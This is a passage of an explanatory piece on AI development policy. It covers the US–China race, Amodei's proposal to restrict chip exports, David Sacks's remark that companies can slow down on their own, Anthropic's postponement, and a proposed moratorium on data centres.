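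Winning the race would be worth little if the winner couldn't control what it had built. Supporters of Trump's policy can reply that an American slowdown would only let a rival create the same danger. Amodei accepts part of this, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies can slow down. Withholding the chips makes the global agreement harder to reach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

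David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. He told them they could slow down without anyone's permission if their models frightened them. Anthropic's postponement shows that a company can do this to some extent. But if one company waits while its competitors carry on, the dangerous system may arrive almost as soon, which is why the signatories of the July letter wanted tools that cover everyone.

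Some members of Congress would reverse Trump's default by halting the construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from AI's dangers. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to do this, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, in June 2026. It has not become law, though the Democrats' victory in the November elections made investors expect closer scrutiny of AI. Even strict limits might have little effect at first. Praveen Agrawal, a banker interviewed in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), expects the data centres already under construction to keep leading to better models until 2028.
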